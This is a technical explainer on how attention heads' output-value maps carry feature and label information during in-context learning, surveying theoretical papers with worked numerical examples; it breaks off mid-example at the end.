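# How attention layers encode feature and label information during in-context learning

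## Attention heads, labelled prompts and the output-value map

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The term goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the language model GPT-3. Its few-shot tests put as many worked examples into the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and involved no further training. A short prompt is enough to show the idea:

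```
The train was late again -> bar
My sister won her race -> foo
The roof leaks when it rains -> bar
We found a lovely spot for lunch -> foo
Nobody answered the phone ->
```

The correct answer is bar. Ordinary text doesn't pair bad news with bar or good news with foo, so a model that answers correctly has to get the pairing from the four lines above the question. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) study prompts like this in three language models with three to four billion weights each.

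These models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Most layers have an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Because tokens interact only in attention, whatever the examples contribute to the answer must pass through attention layers. That contribution could be the labels themselves, the class of each example's input, or some summary of the whole task. Telling these apart requires knowing what a single attention head computes.

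### Inside an attention head

At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's learned embedding vector, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of this field's vocabulary, gives the vector's size as hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

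An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. Three of the matrices turn it into a query $W_Q x_j$, a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it has access to. A softmax then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

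$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((W_K x_j)^\top W_Q x_i\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((W_K x_k)^\top W_Q x_i\right)}$$

(Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant.) The head averages the values with these weights, and its fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, brings the average back to the size of the residual stream. All of this last part is linear, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

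The layer adds $h_i$ and the corresponding vector from every other head to the residual stream at position $i$. Textbooks usually say instead that the layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, so it makes sense to study heads one at a time.

In the formula, the key-query map $W_K^\top W_Q$ sets how strongly one position attends to another, and the output-value map $W_O W_V$ determines what the head passes on. The output-value map acts on each position's vector in the same way, whatever the attention weights are. Only the product $W_O W_V$ matters here, because any invertible change to $W_V$ can be undone in $W_O$. Values often have just 64 or 128 entries, so the map can carry at most that many independent directions, and a head drops most of the vector at any position it attends to.

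Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a model that has only attention layers, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. The second output is a linear function of the tokens. They also found that the split has a drawback in small trained models. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. This is because "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and the output-value map turns "keep" into the same vector for both.

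### Input and label in one column

Most of the mathematical work on in-context learning uses a simplified prompt, in which each example takes up a single position and its label sits directly beneath its input:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_l & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_l & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Li, Wang and colleagues call the upper part of a column the feature embedding and the lower part the label embedding in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (2024). The last column holds the query, the new input, with a zero where its label would go. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues made influential early use of this stacked format in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), where they showed that one attention layer without a softmax can reproduce a step of gradient descent on the examples. The format is still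 standard. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* by Deng, Lin and colleagues and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, both from autumn 2026, rely on it.

When each column of the prompt holds an example's features and its label, one attention layer can compare the query's features with those in each column and retrieve the label from the one that matches. This format also makes it unusually clear whether the model's answer draws on passed-on features or passed-on labels. In the one-layer model that *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies, the prediction is the bottom entry of the last column after the attention layer. Only the bottom row of the output-value map can affect that entry. The row has one block that multiplies features and another that multiplies the label, so what the answer draws on depends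 on which block is nonzero. This holds only when no feed-forward layer follows, because the neurons in such a layer can use the other rows too.

Li and colleagues add a simple account of what an input consists of. Every input is a relevant pattern plus some amount of an irrelevant one:

$$x = \mu_j + \kappa\, \nu_k, \qquad |\kappa| \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

All the patterns $\mu$ and $\nu$ are orthogonal and have the same length. Each task uses two relevant patterns. Inputs that contain the first have the label $+1$, inputs that contain the second have $-1$, and any other input has a random label. Irrelevant patterns never determine the label. With $M_1$ relevant patterns there are $M_1(M_1-1)$ such tasks, and each relevant pattern stands for $+1$ in as many of them as it stands for $-1$, so a model gains nothing by memorising a label for a pattern. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used six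 relevant and 24 irrelevant patterns, which gives 30 tasks. They trained a one-layer model on six of these tasks and tested it on the other 24.

The smallest version of this set-up has two relevant patterns, $\mu_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $\mu_2 = (0,1,0)$, one irrelevant pattern, $\nu = (0,0,1)$, and a label embedding $q$ that is a single number, $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the prompt gives $\mu_1$ with the label $+1$ and $\mu_2$ with the label $-1$, and then asks about $\mu_1$:

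$$\begin{pmatrix} \mu_1 & \mu_2 & \mu_1 \\ +1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the key-query map multiply the overlap between two inputs by 2.2 and disregard labels. The query then scores 2.2 against the first example and 0 against the second. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, the softmax gives the examples weights of 0.9 and 0.1. (The query does not attend to itself, a common convention in these models.) The weighted average of the two columns is

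$$0.9 \begin{pmatrix} \mu_1 \\ +1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} \mu_2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} (0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averaged features are $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and the averaged label is 0.8, which has the correct sign. If the first input had been $\mu_1 + 0.3\nu$, the third feature entry would be 0.27 and nothing else would change. Swapping the two labels makes the prompt specify the opposite task. This leaves the averaged features unchanged but changes the averaged label to $-0.8$. Only the label entry of the average differs between the two tasks, so the answer has to come from it. The average still contains the feature entries, and an output-value map may pass them on, drop them or mix them with the label for later neurons to use.

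The figure of 0.9 was chosen for the example. With more patterns, the same key-query map would put less weight on the correct one. When every pattern appears equally often in the prompt, Deng and colleagues give this weight as $e^{\alpha} / (e^{\alpha} + \sum e^{\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the matching pattern's score and the $\beta$s are the others' scores. With $\alpha = 2.2$, all $\beta = 0$ and ten patterns, the weight on the match falls to one half. Training compensates for this. Li and colleagues prove that the relevant part of queries and keys grows during training to order $\sqrt{\log M_1}$, which makes the score of a match grow like $\log M_1$. After training, almost all attention goes to examples that share the query's relevant pattern, and the remainder shrinks as $M_1$ grows.

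### Input and label as separate tokens

Real prompts do not come in columns. In the sentence prompt above, the label is a token of its own, after the input and an arrow. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*, set this sequential format beside the stacked one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & 0 & x_2 & 0 & \cdots & x_{\text{query}} \\ 0 & y_1 & 0 & y_2 & \cdots & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

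One attention layer is no longer enough, as the small example shows. The query $\mu_1$ matches the token that contains $\mu_1$, but that token's label entry is zero, so attending to it retrieves no label. The tokens that contain labels have no features to match, so both score zero against the query and receive the same weight, and the labels $+1$ and $-1$ cancel. Xing and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of the input's entries. For the key-query maps they consider, a single softmax layer without position information makes nearly the same prediction for a task and for the same task with every sign reversed. Its error is therefore lowest when it predicts about zero, and that error stays the same however many examples the prompt contains.

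An earlier layer has to supply the missing link between a label and its input. Suppose a head in the first layer attends from each label token to the token before it and copies that token's features into the label token. The first label token becomes $(\mu_1, +1)$ and the second becomes $(\mu_2, -1)$. These are the columns of the stacked format, so a second layer can match the query against them as before. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement, in which one head's output becomes part of a later head's keys, K-composition. The output-value map therefore has to move features in the first layer and labels in the second.

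Xing and colleagues tested this with five-dimensional inputs and 30 examples per prompt. After 50,000 training steps, two-layer models with a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, had learned the task. One-layer models and two-layer models without the mask had not. In their proof, the first layer gives each token the plain average of itself and everything before it, without matching inputs to labels. The mask makes this average different at every position, which preserves enough of the pairing for the second layer to use. Without the mask, every token would receive the same average. Exact copying is therefore not strictly necessary, but averaging is a poor method, since the error bound in the proof shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of examples. When the researchers added positional encodings, vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, the first layer's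 attention at a label token shifted towards the matching input, and predictions improved.

Other trained models show the same division of labour. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on alternating input and label tokens. Just before its error fell, the first layer's output became sensitive only to the neighbouring token. The finished model performed as well as one step of gradient descent, not two, as expected if the first layer is used to pair inputs with labels. Training took about ten times as long as in the stacked format. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly find by analysis that in deeper models without a softmax, one layer joins inputs to labels and all the remaining layers do the learning. They assume in advance that the weights handle features, labels and positions in separate blocks, which makes a clean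 division easier to find.

In a language model the first step is harder, because the input is a whole sentence rather than a single vector to copy. The label token's embedding identifies the label but not the class of the preceding sentence (good news or bad news). Gao and Gao find that heads in the middle layers write this class into the label token, and that heads in later layers then match on it. The stacked format therefore represents the later heads' input reasonably well, but it treats the first step as already done, whereas a real model has to perform it.

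### The same letters for different weights

Anyone who compares these papers will meet the product $W_O W_V$ in several of them, and it does not always mean the same thing. The most consequential case is Li and colleagues. Their model is

$$F = a^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_O \sum_i A_i\, W_V\, p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th column of the prompt, $A_i$ is the query's attention weight on it, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. $W_O$ here is the first layer of the feed-forward network, with one row for each neuron, and the head has no output matrix of its own. A row of $W_O W_V$ is the direction in a prompt column to which one neuron responds. In Elhage and colleagues the same product describes what a head adds to the residual stream, before any neuron has acted on it. A theorem about the first product is thus partly a theorem about neurons, and does not carry over to the output-value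 map of a head in a language model without further argument.

Other papers reuse the letters in other ways. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) has an output matrix that skips the residual stream, and *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) merges the matrices under new names.

| Work | Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | $W_O W_V$ | the output-value map, which writes to the residual stream |
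| He and colleagues | $OV$ | the same map |
| von Oswald and colleagues | $P W_V$ | the same map, with $P$ as the output matrix |
| Dong and colleagues | $V$ | the same map as a single matrix |
| *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* | $V$, $P$ | $V$ acts as the output-value map; $P$ is the merged query and key weights |
| *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* | $W_O$ | a map from the averaged values straight to the scores of possible answers |
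| Li and colleagues | $W_O$ | the first layer of the feed-forward network |

In other papers, the researchers set the output-value map by hand instead of training it. Deng and colleagues fix the value matrix so that it passes on only the label entry, because earlier work found this form to be optimal or close to it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* fixes it to the identity, which passes on the whole column. Both choices make it easier to study where a head attends, but neither paper provides evidence about what output and value weights training would produce.

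## Output-value weights that pass on labels, and those that also move inputs

When each column of the prompt holds features above and a label below, an output-value map has four blocks, one for each route from features or label to features or label. A label-only map uses just the route from label to label. The simplest map that also moves inputs adds a multiple of the identity for the features:

$$\text{label-only: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & m \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{features and label: } \begin{pmatrix} a I & 0 \\ 0 & m \end{pmatrix}$$

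In the earlier example with two patterns, the head's average column had the features $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and the label 0.8. With $m = 1$, the label-only map adds 0.8 to the label entry of the query's column and leaves the query's features unchanged. The second map, with $a = 0.5$, also adds $(0.45, 0.05, 0)$ to the features, which moves the query towards the example it matched.

Moving the features matters only if another layer follows, because that layer computes its attention from them. If the model's answer is the label entry straight after this layer, the moved features go unused. Two studies examined weights learned in training. In the single layer they trained, He and colleagues found maps that move only labels. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, trained up to five layers and recovered maps that move features and labels together.

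### One layer trained on linear regression

In He and colleagues' experiments, every prompt has its own hidden weight vector $\beta$, and each label is $y_i = \beta^\top x_i$ plus a little noise. The inputs are five-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and a prompt contains 40 examples. They started all four matrices of every head from ordinary random values and trained them for 500,000 steps to reduce the squared error of the predicted label.

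Whatever the number of heads, the weights settled into the same form. The key-query map became a multiple of the identity on the features, $wI$, and disregarded the labels in the examples. The bottom row of the output-value map, the only row that can affect the answer in this model, became zero everywhere except at the label entry, where it had some value $m$. Each head $h$ therefore contributes a weighted average of the labels, multiplied by its own $m_h$:

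$$\hat y = \sum_h m_h \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\exp(w_h\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_j \exp(w_h\, x_j^\top x_{\text{query}})}\; y_i$$

where $L$ is the number of examples. The upper rows of the map remain unconstrained, so the experiment provides no evidence about what they would carry in a deeper model.

A short calculation explains why the feature part of the bottom row vanishes. Call that part $u$, and write $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ for a head's average features and average label. Attention depends only on the inputs. Replacing $\beta$ with $-\beta$ therefore reverses the correct answer and, noise aside, $\tilde y$, but leaves $u^\top \tilde x$ as it was. Since $\beta$ and $-\beta$ are equally likely, the cross terms average to zero:

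$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - m\tilde y - u^\top \tilde x)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - m\tilde y)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(u^\top \tilde x)^2\right]$$

Any nonzero $u$ only adds error. This argument assumes that tasks with $\beta$ and $-\beta$ are equally common, much as Li and colleagues balanced their labels. If some values of $\beta$ were more common than their opposites, a nonzero $u$ could reduce error by encoding a default guess.

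Within each head, the label weight $m$ has the same sign as $w$, and across heads the values of $m$ sum to about zero. A positive head attends most to inputs that resemble the query and adds their labels, while a negative head attends most to inputs that point away from the query and subtracts their labels. This suits a linear rule, because opposite inputs have opposite labels. The two-head model ended with $w \approx \pm 0.13$ and $m \approx \pm 3.5$. A four-head model had one positive head, two negative heads that together acted as one, and a dummy head with both weights near zero. It made almost the same predictions as the two-head model.

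### What a positive and a negative head compute together

For small $w$, the exponential $e^z$ is close to $1 + z$. Writing $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the plain averages over the examples, the positive head's weighted average of the labels becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i (1 + w\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_j (1 + w\, x_j^\top x_{\text{query}})} \approx \bar y + \frac{w}{L} \sum_i y_i (x_i - \bar x)^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

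The negative head has $-w$ in place of $w$, which reverses the second term but leaves $\bar y$. Multiplying the two averages by $m$ and $-m$ and adding them removes $\bar y$:

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2mw}{L} \sum_i y_i (x_i - \bar x)^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

This is also the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent. The model's weights start at zero, the loss is the squared error on the examples with their mean input subtracted, and the step size is $2mw$. He et al. call this debiased gradient descent because of the subtracted mean.

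In a one-dimensional example with the rule $y = 2x$, the prompt gives $x = 0$ with label 0 and $x = 2$ with label 4. The query is $x = 0.5$, so the correct answer is 1. With $w = \pm 0.1$ and $m = \pm 5$, the step size is 1. The positive head gives the second example a weight of 0.525, so its weighted average label is 2.1 and its output is 10.5. The negative head gives that example a weight of 0.475, so its weighted average label is 1.9 and its output is $-9.5$. The two outputs sum to 1.0. (The gradient step would have predicted 2 if the mean input had not been subtracted.) Each head's output is far from the answer because most of it is the unweighted average label, 2, multiplied by $\pm 5$. These terms, $10$ and $-10$, cancel in the sum.

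A single head has no partner to cancel $\bar y$, so it has to compromise. In the trained one-head model, $w$ was about 0.52 and $m$ about 1.42. The larger $w$ makes attention more selective, so the labels of similar inputs count for more relative to the overall average. An approximation to the training loss that He and colleagues derive shows the cost. With $d$ input dimensions and noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is

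$$\sigma^2 + \Big(1 - \sum_h m_h w_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1 + \sigma^2}{L}\left[\Big(\sum_h m_h\Big)^2 + d\Big(\sum_h m_h w_h\Big)^2 + \dots\right]$$

where the omitted terms contain higher powers of $w$. For their settings the formula gives a loss of about 0.37 for the best single head and 0.22 for the best pair, of which 0.1 is unavoidable noise.

The same formula accounts for both regularities. While $\sum m_h w_h$ is still well below 1, gradient descent pushes each $m_h$ in the direction of $w_h$ and each $w_h$ in the direction of $m_h$, so a head whose $m_h$ and $w_h$ start with opposite signs tends to end up with matching signs. The term $(\sum m_h)^2$ pushes the sum of the label weights towards zero. The omitted terms favour small $w$ and large $m$. The best step size is $1/(1 + (1+\sigma^2)d/L)$, which is 0.879 here, and the trained pair had 0.887.

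The effective step size better indicates what the model has learned than either weight alone. When other functions, such as $1 + \tanh(x)$, replaced the exponential in the softmax, the trained key-query weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 and the label weights from 1.7 to 3.5, but the effective step size stayed between 0.88 and 1.01. Positive and negative heads appeared every time.

The pair of heads helps with short prompts. The factor $1/L$ multiplies everything in the square brackets, so with enough examples a single head does just as well if $mw = 1$. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves this more generally. In its Gaussian setting with an infinitely long prompt, a softmax head makes the same prediction as a linear-attention head, which uses the scores directly as weights, if the values have no constant offset. *Softmax as Linear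 Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the comparison to training, where both the key-query and the value weights can change.

Linear attention does not need the second head, because its weights have no constant part to cancel. Its weakness is that its trained weights absorb the factor $1/L$. In He and colleagues' tests, a linear model trained on prompts of 40 examples got worse on longer prompts, while the softmax models kept improving up to 100 examples.

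The softmax pair only approximates linear attention, and the approximation is good only when the columns of the prompt average to roughly zero. Two heads with ReLU attention can reproduce linear attention exactly, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, but softmax heads cannot. In the reinforcement-learning test in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, linear attention matched the algorithm it was meant to imitate after training on 5,000 tasks, while softmax models with one or two heads stopped improving early.

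The output-value map stayed label-only in two extensions. In the first, the inputs were correlated, and the key-query map changed from a multiple of the identity to approximately an inverse covariance matrix. What the model learned about the input distribution therefore went into the key-query map. In the second, every example had two labels, which depended on different but overlapping sets of input entries. The output-value maps again passed on only labels, with one weight for each. In a three-head model, one head had a positive weight for the first label and a negative weight for the second, so a head with a label-only map can contribute to both tasks.

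### Proofs that fix the value matrix

These results bear on the proofs mentioned earlier that fix the value matrix. Deng and colleagues fix it in label-only form with $m = 1$, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* fixes it to the identity. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also starts from the identity, and later gives each head a single learned number that scales its output. This number can switch a head off, but it cannot separate labels from features.

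The label-only assumption doesn't explain why a model would drop the features. The identity matrix does pass them on, but in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* the prediction is only the label entry of the output, so passing them on has no effect.

Fixing $m$ at 1 also rules out negative heads and any trade-off between a small $w$ and a large $m$. This does little harm in the setting of Deng and colleagues, where inputs come from a finite set of orthogonal vectors. The head can find examples identical to the query and copy their label unchanged, so 1 is the right value. But Gaussian inputs never match exactly. In the regression formula above, a single head with $m$ fixed at 1 has a loss of at least 0.42, compared with 0.37 when $m$ is free and 0.22 for a pair of heads.

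Wu and Cao (2026) test such an assumption directly in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*. They train a one-layer model to label a query by majority vote among its $K$ nearest examples. Each column holds features, a label and a position code, a vector that identifies the example. At each step, the model attends to the nearest example it has not yet used and writes a new column with the query's features, a running total of the labels and a running sum of the position codes. The key-query map penalises examples whose codes are already in that sum, so attention moves on to the next neighbour. After $K$ steps, the sign of the label total gives the vote.

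This procedure needs an output-value map that passes on labels and position codes with weight 1 and features with weight 0. The next step uses the position codes. If the map also passed on features, the query would move towards its first neighbour, and later comparisons would start from the wrong point.

For their proof, Wu and Cao fix the value matrix in this form and show that gradient descent finds suitable key-query weights. When they instead trained both matrices together from random values, the value matrix still took this form, with entries close to 1 for the label and the position codes and close to 0 elsewhere. Test accuracy was nearly perfect for one, three and five neighbours. They conclude that fixing the matrix merely makes the proof tractable.

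For this task the experiment supports them, but their loss gives the model more guidance than a loss on the label alone would. It compares the whole output column with a target whose features are the query's own. Those features are already in the residual stream, so anything the head adds to them counts as an error. The loss therefore pushes the weights toward zero on features and 1 on labels and codes. He and colleagues scored only the predicted label, so their result is better evidence that a label-only map can arise without a loss that directly targets it.

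### Deeper models that move features and labels together

In classification, as in regression, the output-value weights can pass on labels alone. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) study one softmax head on prompts with several classes, where each label is a one-hot vector. They construct weights in which the value matrix extracts the labels and the key-query map sets how quickly an example's influence falls with distance from the query. With these weights, the head performs one step of gradient descent on a similarity-based classifier, with a step size that depends on how many examples lie near the query. The predictions and sensitivities of trained models closely match those of this algorithm.

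Having only one head limits the model less here than in regression. Every prompt contains equally many examples of each class, so the average label adds the same amount to every class score. This doesn't change the output of the final softmax over classes, so no second head is needed to cancel it.

Lutz and colleagues study a similar task in deeper models. Each prompt has three hidden class directions, and an input belongs to the class whose direction it overlaps with most. The prompt contains 64 labelled examples with seven features each. The models have one, two or five attention layers, each with a single softmax head, and no feed-forward layers. Accuracy rises with depth and is competitive with standard linear classifiers fitted to the same examples, but the trained weight matrices show little visible structure.

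The researchers suspected that arbitrary choices of coordinates were hiding the computation. The task has natural symmetries: reordering the features changes nothing, and renaming the classes only renames the answer. Ordinary training does not require each layer to respect this. They therefore trained a second set of models with a constraint. At every layer, a random permutation $P_\ell$ shuffles the feature entries among themselves and the class entries among themselves. The layer computes its attention output, and the inverse permutation restores the original order before the output joins the residual stream:

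$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + P_\ell^\top\, \mathrm{Attn}(P_\ell Z_\ell)$$

A single fixed permutation would have no effect, because the weights could absorb it. With a new permutation each time, the layer has to work in every ordering. The researchers shuffle only during training.

In the constrained models, both the key-query map and the output-value map of each layer came close to the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} a I_7 & 0 \\ 0 & g\left(I_3 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right) \end{pmatrix}$$

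The upper block multiplies all features by the same number. The lower block is a centred identity: it subtracts the average over the three class entries and multiplies the rest by $g$. Write $a$ and $g$ for the two numbers in the key-query map, $a'$ and $g'$ for those in the output-value map, and $y^c$ for a centred label. Each layer then makes two linked updates:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + a' \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j \qquad\qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + g' \sum_j A_{ij}\, y_j^c$$

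The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are proportional to $\exp(a\, x_i^\top x_j + g\, (y_i^c)^\top y_j^c)$, and the sums run over the labelled examples. Examples attend to each other if they have similar features or the same label, and the same weights then move both their features and their labels.

In a simplified case where the label term dominates, each example attends equally to all examples of its own class. If the class mean is $c$, every member moves by $a'c$, so the mean becomes $(1 + a')c$ and the differences between members stay the same. With $a' = 0.08$, the value used in the simulations, five layers multiply the distance between class means by about 1.47 without increasing the spread within a class. Moving the features thus gives later layers an easier problem than the first, whereas a label-only map would leave every example where it started.

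The query has no label at first, so in the first layer it attends by features alone. It moves towards the examples it resembles and takes on some of their label information, which then helps determine where it attends in the next layer. Lutz and colleagues prove that if the classes are well enough separated and attention is sharp enough, the query's advantage for the correct class grows by a factor of at least $1 + a'$ per layer.

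Moved features are useful only if a later layer uses them, so $a'$ has no effect on the answer in the last layer, which is the only layer in a one-layer model. The findings of He and colleagues and Lutz and colleagues are therefore compatible, since one concerns the final step, where only the label matters, and the other mainly concerns earlier layers.

The recovered rule also suggests that unlabelled examples should help, since they add information about where the classes lie. The researchers gave a five-layer model eight labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled ones, with inputs shifted slightly towards their class directions. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as they added unlabelled examples. This result fits the rule but does not establish that features move, because with label-only maps, unlabelled examples could still pick up labels from their neighbours in one layer and pass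 them on in the next.

### Original computation or neater equivalent

The clearly structured weights come from the constrained models, so Lutz and colleagues used several comparisons to test whether that structure also explains how the unconstrained models work. They measured how the class scores respond to small changes in the query and in each example, and how closely the predicted probabilities agree. They also replaced the weight matrices with the simplified form and compared its outputs with those of the unconstrained models.

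| Compared with unconstrained models | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained models | probability of the correct class, averaged over five training runs | $R^2$ above 0.98 |
| Constrained models | response to changes in the query | rank correlation above 0.95 |
| Constrained models | influence of each example | rank correlation about 0.8 |
| Extracted rule, three numbers per matrix | outputs | $R^2$ about 0.96 |
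| Extracted rule, two numbers per matrix | outputs | $R^2$ about 0.9 |

The correlation of 0.8 is at least as high as the correlation between two unconstrained models from different training runs. As a control, the researchers compared one model's results on two unrelated prompts and found correlations of about zero. They therefore call the constrained model a "faithful proxy" and say that the constraint changes how the weights express the algorithm but not the algorithm itself.

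The comparisons only cover how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, so they can't show that two models compute those outputs in the same way. Sensitivities are a stricter test than predictions, but two models that compute the same function have the same sensitivities however they compute it. For example, the two-head and four-head regression models make nearly identical predictions with different sets of weights. The constrained classifier was also trained separately, rather than obtained by rewriting the weights of an unconstrained one. Averaging over five runs before calculating $R^2$ also removes some of the differences between individual models.

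The symmetry constraint explains only part of the result. Each weight matrix has 100 entries, and a matrix that respects all the permutations can still have six independent numbers. One of them is the coefficient that moves features, which could have been zero under the constraint. The symmetry explains why this coefficient is the same for all seven features, but training made it nonzero and made the blocks that would mix features with labels vanish.

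The researchers found the same form when they trained constrained models to assign inputs to the nearest of several centres. This is good evidence that the rule suits more than one task, but it adds little about unconstrained models because these models were constrained too. The researchers note that the method is best suited to mechanisms that commute with permutations, and they leave open whether some problems require a transformer to break the symmetry.

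The results suggest that training can find a solution that moves features and labels together, and that this solution predicts the behaviour of ordinary models well. Showing that ordinary models also use it would require intervening in them, for example by deleting what an early layer adds to the feature entries and checking whether the later layers still find the right class.

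## Trained neurons that combine an average input pattern with a label direction

Feed-forward neurons between an attention head and the model's answer can use both the features and the labels in the head's output. Li and colleagues analyse a small model with one softmax attention layer followed by one layer of ReLU neurons. They say they give the first proof that training produces in-context learning in a transformer whose attention and feed-forward layers are both nonlinear. Earlier training proofs simplified at least one of the two. The proof also shows that, after training, each neuron that matters responds to the average of all relevant patterns and to the direction of one label.

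### Tasks, prompts and model

Inputs have the form given earlier, $x = \mu_j + \kappa\nu_k$, and two relevant patterns determine the labels in each task. The label $+1$ is embedded as a vector $q$ and the label $-1$ as $-q$. In a training prompt, each of these two patterns appears in a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the examples on average. The remaining examples are distractors that contain other relevant patterns with random labels.

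Write $r_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_O W_V$, $p_s$ for the columns of the prompt and $A_s$ for the query's attention weights. The model's output is then a sum over $m$ neurons:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(r_i \cdot \sum_s A_s\, p_s\Big)$$

Each output weight $a_i$ is either $+1/m$ or $-1/m$. Its sign is random and stays fixed during training, so each neuron can push the answer towards only one label. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\ 1 - zF)$, where $z = \pm 1$ is the correct label. It reaches zero once $F$ has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

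The theorem requires each relevant pattern to stand for $+1$ in as many training tasks as it stands for $-1$. As few as $M_1$ tasks can meet this condition, by pairing $\mu_1$ with $\mu_2$, $\mu_2$ with $\mu_3$, and so on, until the last pattern is paired with $\mu_1$. With at least on the order of $M_1^2 \log M_1$ neurons, large enough training batches and long enough prompts, the trained model then has a small loss on all tasks, including tasks not used in training. In simulations, the error on unseen tasks was substantial with fewer than $M_1$ training tasks, and about zero once the training tasks covered every pattern with both labels.

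The distractors do little harm because attention concentrates on examples that share the query's relevant pattern. Li and colleagues compared the trained transformer with logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour rules fitted to the same prompt examples. The transformer had little advantage when 80% of the examples contained a deciding pattern, but at 60% it needed the fewest examples to reach a low error.

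### What a large neuron responds to

Split each row into a feature part $r_i^x$ and a label part $r_i^y$, and let $\bar\mu = \frac{1}{M_1}\sum_j \mu_j$ be the average of all relevant patterns. Training leaves a constant fraction of the neurons with large rows, and the other rows are at most of order $1/\sqrt{M_2}$ in length, where $M_2$ is the number of irrelevant patterns. Proposition 4.5 in Li and colleagues' paper gives the directions of the large rows:

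$$\cos(r_i^x,\ \bar\mu) \ge 1 - \frac{O(1)}{M_2} \qquad\qquad \cos(r_i^y,\ \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\, q) \ge 1 - \frac{O(1)}{M_1}$$

The feature part of every large row therefore points almost exactly along $\bar\mu$. The label part points along $q$ if the neuron's output weight is positive and along $-q$ if it is negative.

Since the patterns are orthogonal and have the same length $\beta$, their average has the same inner product with each of them, $\bar\mu \cdot \mu_j = \beta^2/M_1$ for every $j$. The feature part therefore indicates that a relevant pattern is present, but not which one. It also cannot favour either label, because positive and negative neurons share the same feature part and differ only in their label part.

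One step of the proof is incomplete. The proof shows that a large neuron's response to any relevant pattern exceeds a common lower bound, and that its response to an irrelevant pattern is at most $1/M_2$ as strong. It then treats the responses to all relevant patterns as equal, which does not follow from a lower bound alone. Equality is plausible, though, because training samples the patterns equally often and balances their labels.

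Small-scale simulations support the result. Li and colleagues tracked the feature parts of five neurons and the label parts of ten over 400 epochs of training. In all but a few neurons, the feature parts grew and turned towards $\bar\mu$, and the label parts turned towards $q$ or $-q$, depending on the sign of the output weight.

### The small example, completed

In the example from the first section, the prompt gives $\mu_1 = (1,0,0)$ with the label $+1$ and $\mu_2 = (0,1,0)$ with $-1$, and the query is $\mu_1$. Attention produces the averaged features $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and the averaged label 0.8. Now add two neurons of the kind that Proposition 4.5 describes. With two relevant patterns, $\bar\mu = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so the rows are

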